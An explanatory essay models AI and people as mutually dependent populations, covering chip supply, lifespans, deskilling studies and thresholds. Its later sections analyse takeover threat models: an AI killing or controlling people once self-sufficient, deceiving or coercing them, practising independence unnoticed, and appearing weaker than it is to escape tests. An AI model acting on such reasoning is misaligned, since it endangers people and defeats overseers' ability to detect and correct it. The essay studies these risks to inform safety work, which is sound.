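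Salvage can support this population only for a limited time, because the stock of old chips shrinks while the AI population grows. Suppose there are 100 million chips, 9 per cent of them fail every year whether in use or not, and the AI population starts with one unit, needs one chip per unit and doubles every year. It would be using every surviving chip after about 23 years, with 11 million units. If it doubled only every five years, it would reach that limit after about 79 years, with some 58,000 units. From then on it would shrink by 9 per cent a year unless it had learned to make chips.

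A shortage of computing could bring the deadline much closer. If each human-level AI needed 10,000 chips instead of one, the same 100 million chips could run only 10,000 AIs, perhaps too few to operate mines and factories. Today's strongest models run across many chips, so the assumption of one chip per AI applies only to a much more efficient future AI. Robots might also become less precise with each generation built from scrap, and the population would then fail before it ran out of chips.

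Making chips might be easier for this population than today's factories suggest. The chip industry minimises cost, but an AI rebuilding from scrap could accept slow, expensive methods that need fewer suppliers. For example, electron-beam machines, which draw patterns directly onto a chip, are much simpler than the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. They are far too slow for commercial production, so an AI would need enormous numbers of them. One sceptic guessed that if civilisation collapsed before AI had automated the economy, steady robot production would take at least 300 to 3,000 years to establish, because accessible resources would be scarcer and the AI would have little computing power. Most of the salvaged chips would have failed long before then.

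## Which side of the threshold are AI and people on now?

Today's AI is like an obligate species whose partner can thrive alone. AI would die out if human capacity fell too far, but people can live without AI, so the two do not face a joint threshold. The critical level of human capacity is very uncertain, and under plausible assumptions it could be anywhere from about 5 to 70 per cent of today's level.

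### AI can grow from almost nothing

An obligate population can grow from a single individual if its partner is abundant enough without it. About 2.5 billion people were alive in 1950, when there was practically no AI, and people have built every AI system since. AI therefore has no Allee threshold in its own numbers.

The recent growth figures don't suggest an Allee effect either, which would make growth slower when AI was scarcer. According to the research group Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is weak evidence, though, because Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to a new Nvidia chip.

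A joint threshold also requires that more AI raises human capacity enough to support still more AI. If human capacity would be much the same without AI, human capacity alone determines whether AI grows or dies out.

### Estimating the critical level

The saturating model gives a rough estimate of the critical level. In this model, H is human capacity, set to 1 today, and people's help adds bH/(1 + H) to AI's per-capita growth rate. This assumes h = 1, so today's help is half the maximum. The value of b then follows from how fast AI is growing and how fast it loses hardware.

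The growth estimate here is based on the 2.5-fold yearly increase in new capacity. The model uses the growth of total capacity, which eventually reaches the same rate if additions keep rising by the same factor each year. Epoch AI's figures for the total are similar. It estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. A 2.5-fold yearly increase is a per-capita growth rate of ln 2.5, or about 0.92 a year.

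For losses, take 0.25 a year, which means that an average chip lasts four years. Today's growth rate is then

b/2 − 0.25 = 0.92

so b is about 2.33. AI shrinks when 2.33H/(1 + H) is less than 0.25, which happens when H is below 0.25/(2.33 − 0.25), or 0.12. On these assumptions, AI would die out if human capacity stayed below about 12 per cent of its present level.

Even with human capacity above 12 per cent, AI could still shrink from its present size. The estimate leaves out crowding, such as competition between AI systems for electricity, so it applies to a small AI population. With human capacity at 20 per cent, a large AI population might decline for years and then settle at a smaller size.

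Using a threefold increase instead of a 2.5-fold one lowers the critical level only from 12 to 10 per cent. But counting chips instead of computing power would give slower growth and a higher critical level, because computing power grows partly as newer chips get better. Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's AI chips by the manufacturer Broadcom rose about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power shipped doubled.

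### How long does a chip live?

The loss rate matters more, but the evidence for it mixes physical failure with the retirement of working chips.

Estimates based on retirement and market value suggest that AI chips have short lives. The National Law Review contrasts the four to six years that Nvidia defends (a rate of about 0.17 to 0.25 a year) with the two to three years proposed by the investor Michael Burry (about 0.33 to 0.5 a year). Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains why a working chip might be switched off. A data centre with limited power earns more by giving it to a newer, more efficient chip, and an old chip is not worth running if its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns.

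Estimates of physical failure are lower. The 9 per cent a year attributed to Meta comes from a calculation that Tom's Hardware describes. In 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 148 interruptions caused by GPU faults and 72 caused by faults in the GPUs' memory. The total of 220 is equal to 1.3 per cent of the number of GPUs, or about 9 per cent over a year. An interruption does not always mean that a chip has permanently failed, so the true rate of permanent failure could be lower while the chips are young.

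Physical failure is the better guide near the critical level, because few new chips would be available to replace old ones that still worked. But repairs would slow down and the chips would age, so 9 per cent may be too low. The value of 0.25 is a compromise.

### The unknown shape of the curve

The largest uncertainty is how the help AI gets from people would change as human capacity fell. The formula H/(1 + H) assumes that people could partly make up for a shortage, so halving human capacity would reduce their help by only a third. If AI needed several things at once and each became scarcer, help would fall much faster.

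If AI needs both chips and power, and the supply of each is proportional to human capacity, the benefit might follow H²/(1 + H²), much as the growth of a leaf-cutter garden depends on the square of the ant biomass. With four such needs, it might follow H⁴/(1 + H⁴). All three formulas equal one half today, so each matches the current growth rate with b = 2.33.

| Human capacity | AI growth per year, H/(1 + H) | AI growth per year, H²/(1 + H²) | AI growth per year, H⁴/(1 + H⁴) |
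|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +150% | +150% | +150% |
| 50% | +69% | +24% | −11% |
| 25% | +24% | −11% | −21% |
| 10% | −4% | −20% | −22% |
| Critical level | 12% | 35% | 59% |

If people lost half their capacity, AI would still grow by more than two-thirds a year under the first formula but would be heading for extinction under the third. Changing the loss rate as well widens the range of results. In the next table, b is recalculated each time to keep AI's growth today at 2.5-fold a year.

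| Loss rate per year | Critical level, H/(1 + H) | Critical level, H²/(1 + H²) | Critical level, H⁴/(1 + H⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 5% | 22% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 35% | 59% |
| 0.50 | 21% | 46% | 68% |

Even the choice of h = 1 is arbitrary. With the first formula and a loss rate of 0.25, setting h at 0.1 lowers the critical level to about 2 per cent, while a very large h raises it to about 21 per cent.

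We cannot calculate which of these curves is correct, because we have observed AI's growth only near H = 1. Finding the shape would require measurements from a time when human capacity was much lower, and it has not been much lower since AI became a large industry.

Human help to AI could fall slowly, because only a small part of the world's labour goes into AI and people could keep supplying chips and power for a while by moving workers from other jobs. But people in a severe crisis would probably put food, water and medicine ahead of data centres, so AI's share of the remaining capacity might shrink and help could fall fast.

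Evidence from the chip industry favours the steeper curves. For *Assessment of Vulnerability to Disruptions to the Supply of Semiconductors*, Newkirk, Samaras and colleagues interviewed 21 experts about what would happen if particular chips became unavailable. One estimated that a server for training AI, with eight advanced GPUs, also needs about 30,000 simple electronic components. A shortage of one of these cheap parts could hold up the whole server. Carmakers had the same problem in 2021, when a chip shortage cost the US economy an estimated $240 billion. But buyers can sometimes replace a simple part with an equivalent one or redesign the product around it, which makes the curve less steep.

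### Does industry have a minimum scale?

In the estimates so far, human capacity could settle at any level. But industry may have its own Allee threshold, below which it would keep shrinking even if nothing else went wrong. AI would then collapse along with it.

Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) reports the novelist Charles Stross's 2010 guess that maintaining the current level of technology would take at least 100 million to one billion people, or roughly 1 to 12 per cent of today's population. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* excerpts part of his reasoning, which is that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, and that a specialty needing only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year, as well as future trainers.

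The economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2025), noted in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* that the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, made nearly everything a modern economy needed in the late twentieth century, and that their combined population did not reach one billion until 1980. He also estimated that about 600 million people, including those abroad who produce its imports, now supply the United States with its goods and services. Both figures are upper bounds on the minimum population needed, since fewer people might also be enough. One reader of his post guessed that 500,000 to a million people could manage with the right automation.

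These guesses differ by more than a thousandfold, and they count people instead of capacity. A billion well-equipped specialists would have much more than 12 per cent of the world's present capacity to make chips. If the lower guesses are right and AI's needs are strongly complementary, AI would die out long before industry reached its own minimum.

A slow fall in the birth rate would leave a lot of time. Quiggin cites projections in which the world population halves each century after 2100 and reaches one billion around 2400. War, pandemics or economic collapse could reduce capacity much faster.

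### Why a supply network can fail all at once

Stross's minimum concerns the number of experts, but a network of firms can have a threshold even when there are plenty of people. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models firms that each need several essential inputs and can pay to make their supply links more reliable. In the model, production as a whole withstands the failure of individual links, but under some conditions an arbitrarily small shock to the entire system can cause an arbitrarily steep drop in output.

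A simplified example shows how such a drop can happen. Suppose that every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each, that the suppliers are firms of the same kind, and that each link works with probability x. Let ρ be the share of firms able to produce. A given supplier then delivers with probability xρ. The chance that at least one of two suppliers delivers is 1 − (1 − xρ)². The firm needs both inputs, so in a steady state

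ρ = (1 − (1 − xρ)²)²

This equation always has a solution at zero, because firms without suppliers cannot produce. When links are reliable, it has two more.

| Chance that a link works (x) | Share of firms producing | Share below which production collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 38% |
| 90% | 97% | 54% |
| 85% | 86% | 71% |
| 84.375% | 79% | 79% |
| Any lower | None | No stable production |

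The two positive solutions meet at a fold, as they do for a pair of obligate partners. As reliability x falls from 100 to 85 per cent, output declines modestly, but one more small loss stops all production. Even with perfect links, the network collapses if a disaster leaves fewer than 38 per cent of firms working.

The example leaves out the fact that real firms hold stocks, find substitutes and change their products, and it assumes that every firm is equally exposed. It is still useful because it shows that ordinary complementary needs can give industry a threshold even if the number of people and what they know stay the same.

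### Sole suppliers and lost skills

Some features of chipmaking could produce such a threshold. According to *Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the online guide You On AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes essentially all the most advanced AI chips. It uses extreme-ultraviolet machines, fewer than 200 of which exist, that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, says only the largest chipmakers could keep running leading-edge factories as the technology became more expensive. Such a factory needs a large volume of orders, so advanced chipmaking probably has a minimum scale.

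AI could even help to create that minimum. If AI customers supplied most of the orders that paid for leading-edge factories, a sharp decline in AI might close the factories and leave AI without the chips it needed to recover. AI and advanced chipmaking would then be obligate partners. However, AI can run on older chips, and makers of phones and computers also buy advanced ones. Losing the newest factories would make AI slower and more expensive, but it would be unlikely to end it.

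The experts interviewed by Newkirk and colleagues expected lost production to return within a few years. One thought others could replace TSMC's capacity in about two years. Another stressed how much engineering talent would have to be rebuilt, but estimated that new factories for older types of chip would take at most 18 months. The experts estimated that the more demanding remedies, from redesigning a chip to building a factory, would each take at most three years. You On AI gives a longer estimate of at least four years for a new factory.

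The AI population would survive three years without new chips. At a loss rate of 0.25 a year, 47 per cent of the hardware would remain, and 75 per cent would remain if 9 per cent failed each year. But recovery within three years depends on the rest of the industry, including suppliers, universities and power grids, remaining intact.

The electronics industry has survived many local disasters. A set of slides titled *Risk in the Electronics Supply Chain* lists earthquakes that hit chip production in Taiwan in 1999 and chip testing in China in 2008, floods that hit hard drive production in Thailand in 2011, and the 2022 war in Ukraine, which affected the neon supply. In 2024 a flood in North Carolina disrupted quartz mining. None of these events stopped the industry's growth for long, which is consistent with the result that individual failures are usually harmless. They provide little evidence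 about a shock that hits every supplier at once.

Lost skills would be harder to replace than lost machines. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed how hard it is to move chipmaking to the United States, where too few people have the right training. Lee suggested that the main obstacle might be the tacit knowledge of Taiwanese engineers.

People have long disagreed about whether written records are enough to preserve complex skills. Some researchers argue that small, isolated groups lose such skills because too few people master them and pass them on. They call this the "Tasmania effect", after the people of Tasmania, who made fewer kinds of tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Other researchers dispute that small numbers were the cause. In the comments on Crooked Timber's *The Tasmania Effect* (2010), one reader thought that a spaceship's crew could recover any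 skill from the ship's stored information. Another reported that commenters on Stross's blog mostly believed that technical documents were useless without living experts to explain the subtleties. These are blog readers' opinions, and nobody has tested the question for something as complicated as a chip factory.

On this evidence, industry may well have a minimum scale, but it is probably far below today's. This minimum also differs from a joint threshold. Below it, AI would die out because human industry had failed, but a shortage of AI would not have caused that failure, and people could survive it, though probably in much smaller numbers.

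### Could people come to need AI?

A true joint threshold would exist only if losing AI reduced human capacity so much that people could no longer rebuild AI. It would be enough for people to become unable to run power grids and chip factories without AI, even if their survival were not at risk.

On the earlier estimates, a critical level of 12 per cent would produce a joint threshold only if losing AI destroyed more than 88 per cent of human capacity. That figure falls to 65 per cent with two complementary needs and 41 per cent with four.

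Suppose people relied on AI so heavily that without it they would have only 30 per cent of their present capacity, and that capacity fell in proportion to the AI lost. Under the first formula, AI could still grow from nothing, because 30 per cent is more than the 12 per cent required. Under the second, losing about 93 per cent of AI would reduce human capacity to below the critical 35 per cent, and people could not rebuild what was lost. Under the third, losing about 59 per cent would be enough to prevent recovery. No society yet depends on AI this heavily.

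Use of AI is spreading quickly in some kinds of work. Epoch AI reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4 to 25 per cent between April and August 2026, and that 17 per cent of new biology papers acknowledge language models. Spending by OpenAI's researchers on coding agents has recently doubled about every month. These figures do not measure dependence, which is about how much people could do if the AI were taken away.

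Two studies have directly measured whether people's skills decline after they start using AI. One of them, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), covers doctors in four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

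*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students who never had access, but scored 17 per cent lower than them in an exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

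People in both studies got worse at a task but could still do it. The drop from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is a loss of about a fifth in one skill in one profession. If every skill that industry relies on declined as much, human capacity without AI would be around 80 per cent of its present level, well above the critical level in every row of the earlier tables. But the combined loss could be larger if the skills are complementary. If a product required four skills in sequence and each was a fifth weaker, output would fall to 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of its present level.

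Outages also give some evidence of how much people depend on AI. In June 2025 a routine software update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network, and ChatGPT was partly unavailable for hours. People lost a tool they used for work, but power grids and hospitals did not depend on it as they depend on electricity. A short outage is weak evidence, though, because it ends before anyone has to replace the lost help.

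A better test would be to switch off AI in a power company, a hospital or a chip factory for several weeks and measure how much of the work its staff could still do. The result would probably be reassuring today. Widely used chatbots date only from late 2022, so these organisations ran without them about four years ago, and most of the people who ran the organisations then are still working.

That safeguard weakens with time. In Stross's example of 500 experts with 20 retirements a year, careers last 25 years. If companies stopped training replacements because AI could do the work, half the experts would have retired after about 12 years and all of them after 25. As with an extinction debt, the number of working experts would look adequate for years after companies stopped replacing them.

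People are much further from being an obligate partner in the strict sense. About 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die. Losing AI would make the population start shrinking only if the extra deaths and prevented births together came to about 70 million a year. Nothing in the studies of lost skills suggests an effect near that size.

The projected fall in the world's population is not evidence of obligacy either, because falling birth rates would cause it whether or not AI existed.

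### Four possible cases

The relationship between AI and people could take four forms, depending on how much human capacity would exist without AI, how much human capacity AI needs, and whether AI can maintain itself.

| Case | Human capacity | If most AI were lost | If most human capacity were lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People independent | Above AI's critical level, with or without AI | People rebuild it | AI dies out |
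| Human capacity broken | Below AI's critical level, even with AI | The rest dies out too | It has already happened, and AI is declining |
| Both dependent | Above the critical level only with AI's help | AI dies out and human capacity falls further | AI dies out and human capacity falls further |
| AI independent | No longer matters to AI | AI can rebuild itself if enough of its industry remains | AI survives |

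The evidence puts AI and people firmly in the first case now. AI is growing 2.5-fold a year, so human capacity is far above the critical level, and people originally built the whole AI population without its help. Human capacity would have to fall by between about a third and 95 per cent, depending on the curve and the loss rate, to reach the second case, and a fall that large would be a disaster for people long before the last chip failed.

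The second case could follow a global war, a pandemic or an industrial collapse. AI would last for a while on existing chips if people kept the electricity on. Lo and Zhao (2026) model natural selection among AI systems in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* and likewise find that a declining human population weakens AI that cannot restore itself.

Only the third case has the joint threshold described for obligate partners. A model can also rule it out by assumption. For example, *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) gives conditions under which a model of people and AI approaches the same state of coexistence from every starting point. Whether real societies could enter the third case depends on how many skills people stop passing on, which existing studies have barely begun to measure.

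The fourth case requires a self-sufficient AI population, which does not exist, but even partial automation would lower AI's critical level. Suppose automated industry, running without people, could do work equal to 5 per cent of today's human capacity. Under the first formula, the human capacity that AI needs would fall from 12 to 7 per cent, and to zero once machines could do the full 12 per cent.

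The same automation could move people towards the third case. When machines take over a chip factory, AI needs fewer people, but people may lose the ability to run the factory themselves. A joint threshold appears if human capacity without AI falls below the critical level before automation brings that level to zero. A joint threshold is most likely in a partly automated economy, where AI still needs people for some essential jobs and people can no longer do the others without AI. Companies and governments could reduce the risk by continuing to train people for jobs that AI has taken over and regularly checking that they can still do them.

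## Does AI's dependence protect people?

While AI runs on power stations that people operate and chips that people make, killing everyone would also end the AI, so it has a reason not to. This dependence protects people well against a far-sighted AI deliberately killing everyone, but only weakly against an AI taking control of them instead. The protection ends once AI can maintain itself.

### The argument from dependence

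The argument that machines' dependence on people would protect people dates back to at least June 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler made it in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, later collected in *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors. He thought machines would eventually rule, and people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. But he expected the machines to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. If people vanished, he thought, the machines would be at least as badly off as the British would be if every other animal in the country died and foreign trade stopped.

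Butler added that the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. Machines already helped make other machines in 1863, but he thought independent reproduction was very remote. The argument still did not reassure him, and he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

His comparison with horses turned out to be discouraging. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

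AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, made the modern case in reply to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second. The reply has four steps:

1. AI needs people to run the grid, replace broken parts and make chips.
2. An AI that killed everyone would therefore stop running, unless it could do all this work itself.
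3. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running to pursue them.
4. Such an AI would therefore not kill everyone until it was confident that it could maintain itself.

The first step is true today, but the second depends on how quickly an AI could learn the work after the people were gone. AI Impacts argues that even robots with perfect hands would still have to learn the engineers' tacit skills. An AI that killed everyone before learning them would be relying on untested abilities to survive. One reader objected that the post overstates the obstacles because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side. The small AI described earlier, running on salvaged chips and solar panels, might be one way around them.

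The third step does not apply to an AI without long-term goals. AI Impacts accepts this, but replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power and kill everyone. That reply addresses deliberate killing for power, but not a disaster that an AI causes because it fails to work out how it would be affected. Less capable systems are more likely to make that mistake. AI Impacts also notes that some people kill others and then themselves, so an intelligent agent does not always protect its own future.

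### Keeping only the people it needs

Even if all four steps hold, they protect humanity only from extinction. Guesses suggest that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and 50 million would be about 0.6 per cent of the world's population. The true number is probably larger, because those workers need food, housing and spare parts from many others. But estimates of AI's critical level range from about 5 to 70 per cent of present human capacity, and under any of them AI could survive enormous human losses.

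AI Impacts replies that an AI would have to force or persuade all the relevant people to cooperate, which is much harder than winning over a small group of its choosing. The relevant people work in many countries, for rival companies and governments. The reply is strong today because a few holdouts at a sole supplier could stop production. It weakens as automation reduces the number of essential workers and as more places learn to make each essential part.

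### Taking control, or waiting

Cotra agrees that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing the last person, since otherwise they would die too. She adds that they might take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for some physical work. People can also dominate those they depend on. Governments have always depended on farmers for food, and many have treated them harshly.

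An AI could also cooperate for years, become self-sufficient with the help of people it had deceived or coerced, and then turn on everyone. AI Impacts thinks people would notice the preparations, because it is easier to see whether an AI is running chip factories and power grids than whether it is lying about its goals.

That would be true if the AI had to build its industry in secret. But if companies automate their own production to save time and money, as Cotra expects, an AI waiting for independence could practice as part of its job, with its owners' approval, and nobody would take this as a warning.

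Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without them. That doubt would make a cautious AI wait longer, but an overconfident one might kill everyone too early and then fail itself. She suggests using self-sufficiency to decide what to watch for, because a system that tried to take over while still dependent on people would also be trying to become less dependent.

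### Selection for helpful AI

So far the argument has been about an AI that plans ahead. Lo and Zhao ask whether dependence could make AI helpful without planning, through natural selection among AI systems. As before, they count AI in units of computing that each run one copy. Copies that share weights and infrastructure form a lineage. One AI generation is a cycle of training and deployment lasting three months to a year, so a human generation contains M = 25 to 120 AI generations.

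In each AI generation, a shock hits every copy at once with probability p. The shock could be a flaw in shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Copies continue afterward only if something restores them. People can do this, with capacity h_H, and AI may also have some capacity to restore itself, h_A, which Lo and Zhao call autonomous restoration.

A helpful copy spends a fraction c of its output serving people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on multiplying. People try to restore the helpful copies. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how well they tell the two apart. A self-directed copy leaves m successors in a normal generation, and the averages are as follows.

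| Type of copy | Successors in a shock | Successors in a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | s·h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s)·h_H + h_A | m |

Selection favours the lineage whose numbers compound fastest over many generations. A lineage of purely self-directed copies grows fastest in normal times but may lose everything in a shock, while a purely helpful one pays the cost c in every normal generation. The best lineage is often a mixture, and its helpful share is

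p/c − (1 − p)·((1 − s) + h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one.

Suppose shocks hit in 2 per cent of AI generations (p = 0.02) and helping takes a tenth of a copy's output (c = 0.1). If people target their help perfectly and AI cannot restore itself, the favoured share is 20 per cent. It falls to about 15 per cent if people target correctly only 95 per cent of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below about 86 per cent. The share also falls as AI becomes better able to restore itself. Even with perfect targeting, it reaches zero when AI's capacity to do so is about a fifth of people's.

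Dependence makes AI kind in this model only if people can recognise kindness and reward it, which importantly qualifies Butler's argument. If people restored every system alike (s = 0.5), selection would favour no helpfulness, however much AI depended on them, because a lineage that helped would lose fitness while its rivals got the same repairs. People can also reward helpful copies in normal times, and with perfect targeting a reward that offsets the fitness lost by helping is enough to make every copy helpful.

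The mixture depends on copies choosing independently, but copies of one model may well behave alike. Lo and Zhao therefore considered lineages whose copies all act together. These lineages cannot spread their risk, so selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. With the numbers above and 95 per cent accuracy, the favoured level of helpfulness is zero, compared with 15 per cent when copies choose independently.

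### Why a fully dependent AI collapses first

The human population may decline even if some AI activity helps people. In the model, the population has its own positive growth rate, which helpful AI activity raises and self-directed AI activity lowers. Both effects increase with the number of AI copies per person. If a unit of helpful activity does as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, and the effects can grow without limit, at least half of AI activity must be helpful to prevent decline however common AI becomes. If only 20 per cent were helpful, the population would start to decline as AI became more common.

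Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of plausible values, all with no autonomous restoration, to see how often selection would favour enough helpfulness. Selection did so in only 2.4 per cent of them, and in 36 per cent when people also gave well-behaved copies a reward worth a fifth of their normal output. Lo and Zhao stress that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, since nobody knows the true ranges of the values.

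If AI has no way to restore itself, people do not go extinct even when it helps them too little. As people decline, they can restore fewer AI copies, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply. AI then becomes rarer and does less harm. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers cannot approach zero under these conditions. The proof does not establish whether the two populations recover, level off or fluctuate. In the simulated run that Lo and Zhao show, AI collapsed, people recovered, and then AI began to grow again.

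If people lose all capacity to restore AI, the next shock ends the AI population. If the probability of a shock in each AI generation is p, the chance of at least one shock in M generations is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p = 0.02 and M = 50, that is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 per cent within one human generation. Lo and Zhao consider values of p from 0.001 to 0.05, for which the chance ranges from 5 to 92 per cent.

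These figures understate how much today's AI depends on people. In the model, AI needs people only after a shock and keeps multiplying without them between shocks. With p = 0.02, a shock would take an average of 50 generations, or about 25 years, to arrive. A real data centre whose grid had lost its operators would probably fail within days or weeks.

In other ways the proof is too reassuring. It lets the human population shrink indefinitely without reaching zero, but a real population cannot recover from less than one person. Lo and Zhao also assume that the population would grow without AI, whereas projections have it falling later this century for reasons unrelated to AI. The harm in the model builds up gradually through the growth rate, so the proof does not cover an AI that kills everyone at once and then fails.

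### When AI can restore itself

The protection disappears if AI can recover from shocks and outgrow people without their help. The AI population then grows without limit, and what happens to people depends on how quickly helpfulness spreads among AI. More people means more capacity to restore AI, which makes helpfulness more valuable to AI lineages, but as AI copies multiply, any shortage of helpfulness becomes more harmful. If the helpful share passes the required level in time, people keep increasing from then on. Otherwise, they usually decline towards zero.

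Lo and Zhao simulated this race with shocks in a tenth of AI generations, a required helpful share of 32 per cent, and the same starting populations each time. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation slowed AI. The helpful share passed 32 per cent in the fourth human generation, and the human population kept growing. In another run, there was only one early shock, AI multiplied quickly, and the human population fell towards zero. People won within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 random sequences of shocks.

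That 52 per cent comes from one set of invented values and is not an estimate of humanity's chances. It also depends on AI behaviour adjusting to the best mixture immediately. In three other examples, which began just after people stopped controlling which AI systems could multiply, Lo and Zhao found that selection typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to its final mixture. A race that lasts ten generations could therefore end before AI behaviour had adjusted. This could help people or hurt them, depending on whether AI started out more or less helpful than selection would favour.

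In this model, AI could become independent without anyone planning it. If a lineage can put part of its output into its own repair systems, helpfulness drops abruptly to zero once this protects the lineage more than putting the same output into helping people. Growth in the AI population can have the same effect, because a fixed amount of human repair work is spread over more copies. If AI already has some autonomous restoration, that then becomes the more important source of repair.

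People may also stop checking which AI systems deserve help, because checking takes effort while everyone shares the benefit of better-behaved AI. Lo and Zhao show that when the benefit is entirely shared, people who skip the checking do better than those who do it, and checking eventually disappears. They treat checking as inherited behaviour, which changes over generations. Companies and governments could act much faster, and governments could also fund the checking through taxes or require it by law.

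### Bargaining with an AI that needs people less

Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion from a model of two parties dividing resources. People receive a share x and AI receives the rest. If people receive at least a share x̄, enough to sustain the labour and institutions that AI depends on, AI produces κ per unit of resources, where κ measures its capability. If they receive less, AI produces only θκ per unit. The fraction θ measures AI's independence. It is 0 for an AI that can produce nothing without people and 1 for one that doesn't need them.

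The quantity x_h is the share that leaves people exactly as well off as they were before AI. In Mohseni's main example, it is 1 divided by the factor by which AI has raised the productivity of resources in human hands. If AI makes them four times as productive, x_h is 0.25.

Suppose the AI cares nothing for people and they cannot harm it. Alone, it has all the resources but only a fraction θ of its productivity, so it produces κθ. With people's help it produces κ(1 − x), which is larger only if x is below 1 − θ. People gain only if x is above x_h, and they can help only if x is at least x̄. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

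θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

The larger of x̄ = 0.3 and x_h = 0.25 is 0.3, so θ must be below 0.7. The table shows the AI's output if it gives people 0.3, the smallest share that keeps them working.

| AI's independence (θ) | Output alone, κ = 10 | Output with people, κ = 10 | Output alone, κ = 1,000 | Output with people, κ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 500 | 700 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 7 | 700 | 700 |
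| 0.8 | 8 | 7 | 800 | 700 |

Capability multiplies both outputs equally, so it doesn't change which is larger. A highly capable AI that could produce nothing without people would still have a reason to trade, while a much weaker one that could keep 80 per cent of its productivity without them would not. Today's AI would be close to θ = 0, because it would stop working without people. Capability may still matter indirectly, since a more capable AI may find it easier to become independent, but Mohseni assumes this rather than deriving it.

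A deal that could benefit both sides may still turn out badly for people. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people get either what they would have if talks failed or what the AI must give them to keep them working, whichever is larger. In the example, the AI must give them 0.3, which leaves them better off than before AI. If instead 0.1 were enough to keep them working, and a conflict would cost them a fifth of their pre-AI welfare, the AI could push them down to 80 per cent of that welfare. They would accept because refusing would be no better.

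How well people would do if talks failed also depends on whether the AI can replace them. If several identical groups can supply the same thing, the AI can play them off against one another, and each gets no more than it would if talks failed. People who control something the AI cannot buy elsewhere therefore have leverage, but others may have none. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small elite that controls the chips stays better off than before AI until AI is nearly independent. In that calculation, everyone else is safe only if the AI cares a good deal about people, and they need that care long before AI is nearly independent.

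People could also gain leverage by threatening damage. If they could destroy a fraction γ of the AI's potential output, a deal acceptable to both would exist whenever the larger of x̄ and x_h was below 1 − θ + γ. Even a fully independent AI would then leave people as well off as before if people could destroy more than a quarter of its output. But the damage people can do may not keep up with the AI's growth. Damage of 5 units is half the output of an AI with κ = 10 but only 0.5 per cent of the output with κ = 1,000.

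Mohseni's condition for a deal does not depend on any particular theory of bargaining, which makes it more robust than the rest of the model. But it assumes that AI acts as one party, that every unit of resources people keep is one the AI would otherwise use, and that the AI's productivity drops all at once when people receive less than x̄. If the drop were gradual, the limit of 0.7 would be less sharp.

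We can learn little from the model about whether people can rely on the deal once they have it. Mohseni addresses this with a second version in which people can stop AI's development before it becomes independent. They stop it if they expect the later deal to be worse than the present one, even when continuing could have benefited both sides. A binding promise from the AI would solve the problem, but the AI might later outwit whoever enforced it. A capable AI would also have a reason to appear weaker than it was if tests were unlikely to catch it, which is another way its wait for independence could escape notice.

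### Stable coexistence under governance

Chakraborty is more hopeful, and proves that people and AI can settle into one stable state from any starting point. Each person and each AI system has a level of physical security, of trust and of social legitimacy, and each AI system also has a degree of freedom to develop. Reducing the whole system to one variable x, the equation is

dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

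Here b is outside support, ν limits growth at high levels, and A is the strength of damping minus the strength of mutual help. Damping includes self-limitation, penalties for conflict, and governance, meaning the rules and institutions that restrain AI. If damping is stronger than mutual help, A is positive and the right-hand side falls steadily as x rises, so it crosses zero only once, at the stable state. If mutual help is stronger, A is negative and there can be three crossings, with an unstable one between two stable ones.

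The proof applies only when A is positive, so it excludes thresholds by assumption. Chakraborty argues for stronger governance because it makes this condition easier to meet. But the condition limits how much partners can help each other, and two obligate partners survive only because their help is strong enough to reverse their decline.

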